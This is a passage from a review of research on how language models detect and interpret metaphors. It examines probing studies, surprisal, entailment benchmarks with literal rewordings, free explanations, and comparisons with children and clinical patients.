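With 100 items and two possible answers, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so 61% and 63% are only just outside that range. Pedinotti and colleagues also picked the best layer after seeing the results on the same 100 items. If 25 layers guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Luck would add less than that here, since the layers aren't independent. Of the 37 metaphors that layer 20 got wrong, layer 1 also got 27 wrong. The upper-middle layers also did consistently well, so there is probably a small real effect. At layer 10 of the base model, the average similarity was 0.836 to the figurative landmarks and 0.827 to the literal ones.

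The results were worse when Pedinotti and colleagues used only the vector of the metaphorical word, such as "lion" in "This fighter is a lion". No layer was significantly closer to the figurative sense, and the first layers were closer to the literal one. BERT's best score was about 49%, no better than guessing.

The GloVe scores suggest why whole sentences do better. GloVe's vectors can't change with context, but it got 13% with the metaphorical word alone and 47% with all the words. The other words account for the difference, since they often belong to the same subject as the figurative landmarks. In "The flowers nodded in the wind", the landmarks are "movement", "wave" and "sway", and "wind" is close to those. A sentence can therefore pass the test partly because of its topic, without any change in the meaning of the metaphorical word.

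Pedinotti and colleagues chose the landmarks by intuition and suggest collecting them from other people instead. The individual answers don't follow familiarity in any obvious way. For example, the best layer got "Laughter is the mind sneezing" right and "Lawyers are real sharks" wrong.

### Classifiers that look for metaphors

A trained classifier can pick up signals that plain similarity misses. In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) froze several models and trained classifiers on their internal vectors to decide whether a word is metaphorical. Half of the examples in each collection were metaphors, so guessing scores 50%. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The table shows the percentage correct for each model, including ELECTRA, a later relative of BERT.

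| Collection | Random weights | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (web and news texts) | 74.86 | 88.25 | 89.30 |
| VUA, all content words | 65.92 | 80.32 | 83.03 |
| VUA, verbs only | 65.97 | 78.29 | 79.96 |
| TroFi (51 verbs in newspaper text) | 67.34 | 68.58 | 68.07 |

The random network does well because it still gives different words different vectors. A classifier can use these to learn which words the annotators usually marked as metaphors. On TroFi, this accounts for nearly all of BERT's score, but on the other three collections the trained models scored 12 to 17 points higher than the random network.

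The classifiers also transferred poorly between collections. One trained on LCC scored 84.26% on new LCC examples, but 62.23% on VUA and 59.49% on TroFi. Changing the language lowered scores less. A classifier trained on a multilingual model with English LCC examples scored 79.40% in Spanish and 83.92% in Russian, where the annotators had followed the same guidelines. Much of what the classifiers learn is therefore how a particular set of annotators defined metaphor.

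In most cases, information about metaphor was easiest to extract from the third to sixth of the 12 layers. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that these layers still contain a word's basic meaning, along with enough context to conflict with it. The landmark method worked best at layer 10 of a model of the same size. Perhaps a model can detect that a word is figurative before it computes the figurative meaning, but the two methods are too different to settle this.

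Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020), in *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, examined systems trained specifically to find metaphors. They used crowd ratings of how novel the metaphors in VUA are, from −1 to 1. "Collapsed" in "Nicholas's grand design collapsed" is at the conventional end, and "goose-step", for following a party line, is at the novel end. A fine-tuned BERT found just under 60% of the metaphors rated above 0.2 and over 70% of those rated lower.

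Rarity explains only part of this gap. Among words that never appeared in the labelled training examples, BERT detected 66% of the most conventional metaphors and 38% of the most novel ones. Neidlein and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly learn the established senses of particular words. The systems did show some generalisation, doing better on a new word if they had seen a synonym. For instance, a system that has seen "attack" used of arguments may also recognise "bash".

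*Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) reports the opposite kind of mistake. Its language model tended to miss highly conventional metaphors, especially those for time, which often have no literal alternative. People also notice new metaphors more easily than familiar ones. If newer models generally behave this way, the weakness that Neidlein and colleagues found may be specific to systems that learn from labelled words.

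Li and colleagues, who could flip a model's label by changing its internal state, used a similar method to change its interpretations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain adjectives and shifted its internal state towards the average state for metaphorical sentences. Before the shift, the model explained "icy" in a description of a pavement as "extremely cold and slippery". Afterwards, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". A second model judged that the shift turned 44% of the literal explanations into metaphorical ones. The internal signal therefore affects which sense of a word the model chooses, even when that sense does not fit the noun.

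### Surprisal and novelty

Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | preceding words)

In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) tested whether novel metaphors have higher surprisal than conventional ones in 16 versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Their collections included VUA and a set from a 2009 brain study by Lai and colleagues, who wrote a conventional and a novel metaphor for each of 104 words. The table shows how often a randomly chosen novel metaphor has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, where 50% is chance.

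| Model | VUA (natural text) | Lai and colleagues (same words in both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 81.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-2, largest | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.5 | 75.2 |

Larger models do worse on natural text and better on the controlled sentences. Momen and colleagues suspect that word frequency explains this. Rare words get higher novelty ratings, and small models give them especially low probabilities. In the controlled sentences, each word appears once in each group, so its frequency can't help tell the groups apart.

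The follow-up by Momen and Zarrieß supports this. On VUA, a word's frequency in general English alone had a rank correlation of 0.66 with novelty. For the smallest Pythia model, the correlation between surprisal and novelty peaked at 0.62 after only 128 training steps, when surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with word frequency. With further training, surprisal's correlation with novelty fell to 0.45. On natural text, then, surprisal can look like a good measure of novelty largely because it measures how rare the word is.

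The 75.2% on the controlled sentences is better evidence that larger models respond to the novelty of a use rather than the rarity of a word. But Lai and colleagues also wrote an anomalous sentence for each word, the equivalent of "I could almost wash victory", and Momen and colleagues left these out. Nonsense should have high surprisal too, so Momen and colleagues' results don't show whether surprisal can distinguish it from a new metaphor.

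## Inference tests with literal rewordings

A model can assign a new metaphor a higher probability than nonsense without knowing what the metaphor means. Inference tests measure whether it understands the meaning by having it read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, a task called natural language inference (NLI). One example in *Meta4XNLI* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2024) begins "You are very outgoing and open with the fans." "You have a really good relationship with the fans" follows from this, "You ignore your fans" contradicts it, and "You meet with your fans after each concert" may or may not be true. Many figurative tests merge the last two answers into "doesn't follow", so that guessing scores about 50%.

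### How researchers made the pairs

Three of the best-known collections pair a figurative sentence with literal partners.

| Collection | Figurative sentence | Partner that matches | Partner that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | The company released him after many years of service | "fired" in place of "released" | "hired" in place of "released" |
| IMPLI | He absorbed the costs for the accident | "paid for" in place of "absorbed" | "the sunlight after" in place of "the costs for" |
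| FLUTE | He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe | "mentally assimilated" in place of "absorbed" | He utterly decimated his tribe's most deeply held beliefs |

Figurative-NLI is the simplest of these tests. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) started from 150 literal sentences. Two experts had replaced the verb in each with a metaphorical one, so that "The tax cut will help the economy" became "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". The metaphorical sentence entails the original but not a version with the opposite verb. This gave 613 metaphor pairs, and a similar method gave 600 simile pairs. RoBERTa-large, trained on the general inference dataset MNLI, got 88.09% of the metaphor pairs and 85.47% of the simile pairs right. It inferred that a face "turning like a ripening tomato" turns red, but not that a family "lying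 like gray slabs of cement" is unconscious.

For *IMPLI*, Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) had two graduate students in linguistics rewrite metaphors and idioms literally. The students also wrote sentences that don't follow from the originals, keeping as much of the wording as they could. For example, they changed "The gun kicked back into my shoulder" to "The mule kicked back into my shoulder". The collection has 1,831 handwritten pairs and about 24,000 that a program built by inserting definitions into existing sentences.

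Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), in *FLUTE*, tried to avoid one-word edits, which can make examples trivial. GPT-3 drafted literal paraphrases and contradictions, and three experts checked and corrected them. The researchers also objected to pairs like the one about sunlight, because using "absorb" in another sense doesn't contradict the metaphor. FLUTE puts the metaphor in the second sentence, while the other two collections put it in the first.

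Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri instead looked for metaphors in existing inference pairs. Among 9,990 pairs available in both English and Spanish, they found 1,247 in which the reader has to understand a metaphor to get the answer. A linguist labeled the Spanish versions, and the English versions use the same labels, so some English labels may be wrong. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, a second annotator agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.64.

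### What one changed word does

The usual measure of how far apart two sentences are is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance. It counts the letters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Changing "fertilize" to "help" takes seven edits, five deletions and two replacements. Changing it to "hurt", the opposite of "help", also takes seven.

So the distance doesn't predict the answer in this example. A model that labeled a pair "follows" whenever the two sentences looked alike would get every pair right where the second sentence does follow and every other pair wrong, scoring 50%. Early models did something like this with idioms. Stowe and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large got only 34.8% of the handwritten idiom pairs right when the second sentence didn't follow, as with "kicked the bucket" and "kicked the bucket on the right". It did much better on metaphors,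 correctly labeling 87.1% of the pairs that follow and 84.0% of those that don't.

Changing only one word also narrows the question, though it doesn't reveal the answer. When everything else is the same, the model only has to compare "fertilize" with "help" or "hurt". It can do so by matching the positive meanings of "fertilize" and "help", without working out what a tax cut has in common with manure.

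### Five collections and seven models

In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri combined the metaphor pairs from these four collections with Fig-QA, whose contrasting phrases they turned into separate yes-or-no questions. The result was 4,315 pairs. They tested seven open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Gemma 3 in two sizes. (All date from 2023 to 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.)

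The researchers wrote five prompts. Two asked for the relation between the sentences, one with worked examples and one without, and two asked a yes-or-no question in the same two ways. The fifth, which they call a chain-of-thought prompt, told the model that it was an expert linguist, explained the task and gave two examples. Chain-of-thought prompts usually get a model to reason step by step before it answers, but this one asked for only "yes" or "no". The researchers also capped the answer at five tokens, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning.

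The choice of prompt greatly affected small models' scores. Llama 3 8B scored 50.3% on Fig-QA with the plainest prompt and 76.2% with the fifth. On IMPLI, it scored 42.4% and 82.9% with the same two prompts. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it contained none of the expected words, so some of the low scores may come from answers in the wrong form.

Qwen2.5 72B did best with the fifth prompt. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri report that it averaged 92.11% on the metaphors and 85.85% on literal versions of the same sentences. Each average leaves out a different collection. The metaphor average matches the scores without Fig-QA, and the literal average matches the scores without Meta4XNLI. Over all five collections, the averages are 90.7% and 86.4%, so the gap is 4.3 points rather than 6.3.

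The table gives Qwen2.5 72B's scores. In the last three columns, the first number is for the metaphors and the second for the literal versions.

| Collection | Pairs | Percentage correct | Edit distance | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 95.43 / 88.58 | 6.07 / 24.22 | 7.33 / 8.10 |
| IMPLI | 668 | 95.04 / 87.57 | 12.37 / 35.21 | 9.10 / 9.66 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.47 / 88.63 | 101.44 / 108.42 | 16.02 / 16.73 |
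| FLUTE | 248 | 87.50 / 86.69 | 23.60 / 37.20 | 8.74 / 9.93 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.24 / 80.57 | 27.31 / 36.32 | 7.00 / 7.58 |

The literal versions serve as a control, since removing the metaphors should raise the scores if metaphors make these questions hard. Qwen2.5 72B instead scored lower on the literal versions in all five collections. These versions were also a little longer and less like their partner sentences, so Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that word overlap and sentence length affect the scores more than metaphor does.

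### What went wrong in the rewriting

Cohere's language model Command R+ wrote the literal versions, and nobody checked all of them by hand. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri examined pairs that Qwen2.5 72B got right with the metaphor but wrong with the literal wording, and describe three kinds of error.

Some literal rewordings still contain a metaphor. "Her mind is a steel trap" became "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", where "sharp" is figurative. Others changed the right answer. When "was Channel's muse for seven years" became "worked as a model", it no longer followed that the woman was Chanel's muse. The model answered that it didn't follow, and the answer key marked this wrong. Other rewordings only made the sentence less similar to the one it was paired with. After "And they felt it rising, rising" became "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height",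 the model accepted that they felt the carpet rising.

The steel trap example may have the same problem as the muse example. Its second sentence is "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant", and someone with an excellent memory doesn't necessarily remember everything. So two of the four examples in the paper may be correct answers that the key marks as wrong. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of error is, but Qwen2.5 72B got only about 200 fewer pairs right after the rewriting, just under 5% of the total. If the rewriting changed the correct answer in about 6% of pairs, that would be enough to explain the drop.

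The error analysis also covers only the 375 answers that rewriting turned from right to wrong. Since the net loss was only about 200, roughly 170 other answers must have gone from wrong to right. The metaphor may have been the obstacle in those pairs, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

Scores also depend on which model writes the literal versions. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had both Command R+ and Mistral 7B rewrite the sentences. The two small models they tried on both sets scored about 2.9 points lower on Mistral's versions, so they kept the Command R+ versions. That gap is about two thirds of the 4.3-point difference between the metaphors and the literal versions for the best model.

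### Do overlap and length explain the scores?

The results give some support to the claim about overlap. If Meta4XNLI is left out, the collections' scores fall with every increase in edit distance, as expected. IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, whose edit distance grew most in the rewriting, also lost the most accuracy.

Meta4XNLI has by far the largest edit distance and a higher score than Fig-QA or FLUTE, but it is barely an exception once its uneven mix of answers is taken into account. The second sentence follows from the first in only about a third of its metaphor pairs, so always answering "no" would score about 66%, compared with 50% on Fig-QA. Qwen2.5 72B covers about 72% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score on Meta4XNLI, and about 70% on Fig-QA.

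Edit distance is also a poor measure of overlap for sentences of different lengths. In Meta4XNLI the first sentence averages about 19 words and the second about 9, and deleting ten words takes about 50 edits even if the remaining words are identical. The difference in length may therefore account for roughly half of the distance of 101. But dividing each distance by the average sentence length leaves the five collections in the same order, so length can't explain the whole pattern.

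The claim about sentence length fits the scores much less well. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score, while Meta4XNLI has the longest sentences and ranks third in score.

Five collections are too few to establish a trend, because they also differ in other ways. Fig-QA's writers tried to be creative, while IMPLI includes everyday metaphors such as "adhere to the rules". Familiar metaphors could be easier for reasons unrelated to overlap.

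The results on Fig-QA, the largest collection, are the best evidence that metaphors matter after all. These are the scores with the fifth prompt.

| Model | Metaphors | Literal versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.93 | 78.20 | +7.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.91 | 76.42 | +1.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.17 | 81.58 | +5.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.42 | 80.67 | +4.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.58 | 79.84 | −1.74 |
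| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.24 | 80.57 | −4.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.48 | 85.51 | −3.97 |

All four small models did better on the literal versions, even though these were longer and overlapped less with the sentences they were paired with. All three large models did worse. One explanation for both results is that removing a metaphor helps models that had trouble with it, but the rewriting sometimes damages the question, which hurts every model. The large models had less trouble with the metaphors, so the damage outweighed the help. Reduced overlap alone doesn't explain their lower scores, because it would have lowered the small models' scores too.

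The FLUTE results can't settle this because the literal scores contain errors. The table lists 84.18% for Qwen2.5 7B, but no whole number of correct answers out of 248 pairs gives that percentage. It is the same as the model's literal score on Figurative-NLI. Qwen2.5 72B's two scores on FLUTE are possible, and they differ by only two pairs.

The paraphrase task of Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the small models' scores. Its items are Fig-QA metaphors that ChatGPT shortened to sentences such as "The politician is glass" and "The politician is a wall", each paired with a paraphrase such as "The politician is transparent". Both sentences overlap with the paraphrase almost equally, and they are about as short as they can be. If short, overlapping sentences made the questions easy, models should have done very well, but the eight models scored between 69.6% and 86.2%, with Qwen2.5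 72B at 81.5%. All scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they were using something besides overlap. The shortening may have made some items harder by removing useful context. For example, a bear that was "the size of a whale after eating a smaller whale" became just "The bear is a whale".

### Other comparisons and newer tests

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's earlier study instead kept the sentences as people had written them and compared pairs that depend on a metaphor with pairs that contain none. Two multilingual models related to BERT and RoBERTa did worse on the metaphor pairs in 10 of 12 comparisons across English and Spanish, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. Both exceptions used Spanish translations of English sentences. The 2026 journal version of *Meta4XNLI*, which also tests left-to-right models, reports a notable drop in performance when the answer depends on a metaphor.

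Qwen2.5 72B's scores suggest the opposite, but the two methods have different weaknesses. Comparing different sentences avoids faulty rewrites, but the metaphor pairs may be harder for other reasons, such as longer or vaguer first sentences. Rewriting keeps the topic and the question the same but depends on the quality of the rewrites.

In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) also write that models are good at spotting metaphors but struggle with inferences that depend on them. They tested whether it helps to tell the model which two domains a metaphor connects. In their example, "rising crime", these would be height and the amount of crime. Scores above 90% on Meta4XNLI don't fit well with the claim that models struggle, though such scores may depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

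*It is not a piece of cake for GPT* (2025) tested models on inference with figurative language and on explaining their answers. It found unexpected limitations in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o compared with much smaller open models.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "follows" means. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a text states from what it only implies, and found that leading inference models often missed the implied kind. Language models trained on their examples learned to recognise it, including in other collections. Their test isn't specifically about figurative language, but the distinction matters for metaphors, whose meaning is mostly implied. The worked example in Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's prompts, that an open person is friendly, is an implication and not a logical consequence. Likewise, the steel trap metaphor implies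 that the woman it describes remembers everything, but this doesn't strictly follow.

Researchers have become more cautious about such scores. Ye and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2026 paper that models link certain metaphorical and literal words in much the same way whatever the context. They suggest that these fixed links help models with conventional metaphors but mislead them on new ones. A pair such as "fertilize" and "help" could be easy for this reason, and a literal control alone wouldn't reveal it.

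### A better literal control

People should write, or at least check, each literal version without seeing the second sentence or the expected answer. Other people should then answer the rewritten questions from scratch, and researchers should drop any pair whose answer has changed. The writers also need a rule for what counts as literal. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri treat even "arrived", said of spring, as a metaphor, and by that standard many ordinary sentences would not count as literal.

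To separate the effect of metaphor from the effect of word overlap, a tester has to vary them independently, as in this invented example about the tax cut. Each cell of the table gives two possible second sentences, and only the first can be inferred from the opening sentence.

| First sentence | Second sentence changes one word | Second sentence uses new wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tax cut will **fertilize** the economy | The tax cut will help the economy / The tax cut will hurt the economy | Lower taxes are going to be good for business / Lower taxes are going to be bad for business |
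| The tax cut will **benefit** the economy | The same two sentences | The same two sentences |

If the scores depend on overlap, they should be similar in the two rows and fall by about the same amount from left to right. If the metaphor is the problem, scores should be lower in the top row in both columns. A model that gets the metaphor right only when a single word differs would do badly in the top right cell and well in the other three. Paired scoring, which gives credit only when the model judges both second sentences correctly, suits this design.

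The tester should also run the second sentences without the first, because a model may simply believe that tax cuts help the economy.

The test could also include a wrong option that is favourable, which would catch a model that relies on whether words sound good or bad. "Fertilize" and "help" are both favourable, so "hurt" is easy to reject. "The tax cut will make the economy fairer" is favourable too, but it doesn't follow from "fertilize". Rejecting it requires knowledge that fertilizer makes things grow.

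## Free explanations and the claim of understanding

An inference question gives the model a possible meaning, and the model only has to judge whether it fits. If the model has to write the meaning itself, it has no second sentence to compare and no options to choose from, but someone then has to decide whether its answer is right.

### What GPT-3 wrote about Fig-QA

Liu and colleagues tested free explanations on a tenth of the Fig-QA test set, about 115 sentences. They gave GPT-3 Davinci each sentence followed by "That is to say," and collected four continuations. They kept only the first sentence of each continuation because later sentences often contradicted it, as in "he was talented. But he was not very talented".

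Three of the researchers labelled every explanation as correct, incorrect or literal, and the majority label counted. "Literal" meant that the explanation only restated the metaphor. They accepted sensible readings that the crowd worker hadn't intended. For example, the man who hustles like a billionaire's son could be living off his father's contacts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations that were correct | 50.8% |
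| Correct explanations, leaving out restatements | 63.9% |
| Sentences with at least one correct explanation out of four | 78.1% |
| Sentences with four correct explanations | 19.3% |
| Sentences whose explanations contradicted one another | 37.7% |

The first two rows imply that about 20% of the explanations only restated the metaphor and about 29% were wrong. The next two rows show that the model was inconsistent. If every attempt had an independent 50.8% chance of success, 94% of the sentences would have at least one correct explanation and 7% would have four. The actual figures are lower than the first and higher than the second, so some sentences were consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. But on 59% of the sentences it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, was set to 0.4.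 Near zero, the model would have repeated its answers, hiding this inconsistency.

The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (on the same scale as kappa). Liu and colleagues attribute this to differing standards of correctness, since they had already left out sentences that were ambiguous without context. The raters knew that a model had written every explanation they read, and they rated no human explanations for comparison.

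In the choice test, Davinci picked the right reading for 68.41% of the sentences, about 18 points above its score of 50.8% for free explanations. That gap doesn't show how much seeing the options helped, because guessing earns 50% on the choice test and almost nothing on free explanations. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it would need to know only 36.8% of the answers to score 68.41%, which would put the free explanations 14 points ahead. But that assumption is wrong, since GPT-3 favoured whichever reading was likelier from the start. The scores also cover different sentences, and only the free test accepts unexpected readings or penalises restatements. A better comparison would count how often the model got the same sentence right in one format and wrong in the other, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

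### GPT-4 against 39 students

In March 2023, Ichien and colleagues gave GPT-4 harder material, 55 metaphors that a literary expert had collected from about 65 Serbian poems. Translators had put them into English in the form "X is Y", as in "A cemetery is a sad theatre". To check whether GPT-4 could recall the originals, the researchers prompted it for missing lines from the 14 poems that its responses indicated it could analyse, but it couldn't supply any. A web search found 19 of the English versions in texts from before 2022.

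GPT-4 and 39 psychology students then interpreted the metaphors. The instructions called them "expressions" and never mentioned metaphor, and GPT-4 was told to keep its answers to a short sentence. Three student raters, who didn't know a machine was involved, gave 2 points to an answer that carried a fitting property from one thing to the other, 1 point for a less fitting property and 0 for no comparison.

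GPT-4's average was higher than every student's. If it had been a typical member of the group, its chance of coming first would have been 1 in 40, and in the researchers' own analysis its advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The students were working for course credit and may not have tried very hard. GPT-4 and the students both did better, by a similar amount, on the 19 metaphors that the web search had found, so GPT-4 showed no special benefit from text it might have read.

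The scoring rule probably helped GPT-4 as well. The model explained "Love is radiance" by calling love "the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives". "Glowing" and "illuminates" repeat the metaphor, and Liu and colleagues' raters might have labelled the explanation literal.

The researchers also reversed each metaphor, so that "A man is a butterfly" became "A butterfly is a man", which makes little sense. People often answered as if they had read the original, for example by explaining that a man goes through phases of growth. They did so 50% of the time and GPT-4 did so 56% of the time, mostly for the same metaphors (a correlation of 0.79). This is better evidence of human-like reading than the average score, because no rater was rewarding answers for restoring the original metaphor.

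Finally, GPT-4 interpreted eight short English poems, six of them unpublished. The poet and editor Koon Woon, who had written three of the poems and didn't know where the interpretations came from, rated seven "excellent" and one "good". But he added, without being asked, that this critic "relies on a formula and perhaps is an AI program", and he found it weak at conveying how a poem feels to a reader. One critic and eight poems are a small sample, but a 0-to-2 scale for fitting properties doesn't measure the weakness he described.

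### Rating newer models

Few published studies have people rate how well models from 2025 and 2026 explain new metaphors. Li and colleagues, for example, instead measure interpretation by accuracy on paraphrases. A 2023 model outscored every student on the Serbian metaphors, so today's best models very probably would too, and the scale used there would not distinguish well between them.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) uses a finer scale. Raters who didn't know who had written what scored each metaphor together with its explanation on four sliders from 0 to 100. On one slider they rated how well the explanation captures why the metaphor works, and on another they rated how fitting the metaphor is. The researchers averaged these two ratings into one score with a reported reliability of 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation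 of about 0.77 between the two. Raters who like a metaphor therefore tend to like its explanation, so a test of explaining should give everyone the same metaphors to explain, as Ichien and colleagues did.

Language models could replace the human raters, but they have weaknesses of their own. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared models' ratings of metaphors with people's. The models matched people well on how familiar mental metaphors are, but only moderately on physical ones, and made larger errors on metaphors that call up a vivid image. According to the study, models also imitate an average rater, and most of the people behind such averages were university students. The study did not cover ratings of explanations, but a model that misjudges how vivid a metaphor is may also misjudge an explanation that depends on the image.

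### Replying to a metaphor

People rarely explain the metaphors they hear, but they do reply to them, and a sensible reply depends on the meaning. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) tested replies to non-literal remarks made by characters in short stories, which they took from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022). They used four kinds of remark: indirect requests, irony, metaphors and remarks that break conversational norms, such as a sudden change of subject.

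GPT-4 wrote two reference replies for each story, one to a speaker who states the real meaning directly and one to a speaker who means the words literally. The tested model wrote its own reply, and GPT-4 decided which reference it resembled more. In the researchers' example, Kelly says she has a list of a million books to read this summer. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as a good reply, and "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts as a literal misreading. The second judgment seems harsh, since someone who had noticed the exaggeration could also call the list ambitious.

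Five open models from 2023 averaged 50–55%, where guessing would score 50%. Writing a reply was harder on average than picking the speaker's intention from a list, but this varied with the model and the kind of remark. Mistral 7B reached 60% when it first wrote out the speaker's intention, and 75% when the researchers told it the true meaning and the type of figurative language.

So Mistral still failed on a quarter of the replies when it already had the interpretation. Marking errors account for part of this. Human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-4 77% of the time. If the human judges and GPT-4 made mistakes independently, GPT-4 misjudged about 15% of the replies, and a perfect model would have scored about 85%. The remaining ten-point gap suggests that a model of that generation could have the interpretation and still not use it. A test that only asks for an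 interpretation, such as "she walks slowly", would miss this failure.

### People who can choose but not explain

Researchers who study children have the opposite problem, since a child may understand a metaphor without being able to say what it means. In *Preschoolers' Comprehension of Functional Metaphors*, Zhu, Goddu and colleagues (2024) asked 24 children aged four and five which of two answers was better, for example "Windows are eyes!" or "Windows are skirts!" The children chose the metaphor 77% of the time. At the end, each child had to say how the two things in one chosen sentence were alike. Half named a shared function or structure, such as being able to see through both. A third gave irrelevant answers, including "I like strawberries and I like going to the pool".

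The children who could explain chose the metaphor 85% of the time, and the other twelve did so 68% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the explainers drove the group's success. But each child was asked to explain only one item, so some of the others might have been able to explain a different one.

Children found it easier to recognise an explanation based on shared function than to produce one. In one experiment, only 26% of 128 children gave a shared function themselves when explaining metaphors such as "roofs are hats". In a later experiment with the same metaphors, 48 other children heard two explanations for each, such as "both keep you dry" and "both have pointy tops", and preferred the shared function 70% of the time.

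The age at which children seem to understand metaphors can therefore differ by several years depending on the task format. *The Development of Metaphor Comprehension and Its Relationship with Relational Verbal Reasoning* mentions researchers who place the ability to paraphrase metaphors between ages 9 and 11. *Linguistic Skills and Socioeconomic Status* reports that children aged three to five understand metaphors in tasks that don't require explaining them, and attributes the later ages in older estimates partly to tasks that do.

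Melogno, Pinto and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in *Reasoning on Figurative Language*. They tested ten autistic boys, ten boys with Klinefelter syndrome (a chromosome condition that often delays language) and ten others, all aged 9 to 12. Multiple-choice questions about idioms barely distinguished the autistic boys from the third group, but asking the boys to explain new metaphors did distinguish them. The groups are small, and because the tests differ in both the kind of figure and the format, the study can't show which caused the difference. Its marking scale is useful because it separates good explanations from partial ones.

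| Score | What the answer does | Example for "Intelligence is a skyscraper" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects the comparison or covers only one side | A skyscraper is full of people who work in it |
| 1 | Uses a feature that is partly physical and partly mental | Intelligence gets built gradually |
| 2 | Matches a mental feature with a physical one | People have different levels of intelligence, as skyscrapers have floors |
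| 3 | Develops the mental side further | As you grow in intelligence you see things from higher up and understand them better |

GPT-4's line about love as glowing warmth would arguably get a 1 on this scale, because warmth is both a physical and an emotional quality.

*A Test for the Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS)* (Arcara and Bambini, 2016) describes an Italian clinical test that uses both formats with comparable material. Patients choose the meaning of 15 expressions from three options and explain 15 others aloud. Each set contains five idioms, five new metaphors and five proverbs. A good general explanation scores 2 points, an incomplete one scores 1, and a paraphrase or literal reading scores 0, so GPT-3's restatements would score 0.

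In a sample of 119 healthy adults, people averaged 98% on the choices and 92% on the explanations. The two scores had a correlation of 0.52, which looks low for tests of the same ability. But short tests on which nearly everyone does well are imprecise, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

0.52 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.80

So in healthy adults, explaining and choosing measure much the same thing, but in patients the two formats can give different results. Arcara and Bambini cite a study of 39 people with schizophrenia and 32 without, in which the patients did worse on every task. Explaining was among the three tasks with the largest gaps between the groups, but choosing was not. The ten-minute version of the test, described in *Development and Validation of a Rapid Tool to Measure Pragmatic Abilities*, keeps both formats.

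Some patients show the reverse pattern. *Flying under the radar* (Ianni, Cardillo and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies in which people with damage to the right half of the brain do badly at matching a metaphor to a picture, but explain the same metaphors aloud better than people with damage to the left half. People with right-sided damage may find the picture task hard because their injury affects how they process images. People with left-sided damage often have aphasia, a loss of language ability, and may understand a metaphor that they can't put into words. In *Differential Effects of Right- and Left-Hemisphere Damage on Understanding Sarcasm and Metaphor* (Giora, Zaidel and colleagues, 2000), 29 of the 31 patients with left-sided damage had language problems, and that group did worse on metaphors than the patients with right-sided damage.

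Ianni and colleagues avoid both problems by using written phrases as options and choosing wrong answers that identify the type of mistake. For "The coffee was a caffeine bullet", the right answer is "energy jolt". Picking "military ammunition" means reading the sentence literally, and picking "soothing lullaby" means finding the right topic but reversing the meaning. "Funny teacher" suggests a more general failure to understand. With this test they found three patients who had trouble with metaphors, although standard language tests showed little or nothing wrong.

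A child or a patient may understand a figurative phrase but lack the words to explain it. A language model does not lack the words, because its training rewards plausible sentences. Tests that ask for explanations can therefore underestimate a child's understanding and overestimate a model's.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this worry into a general argument about tests in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject. It works for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

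In their notation, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation f labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S with this property:

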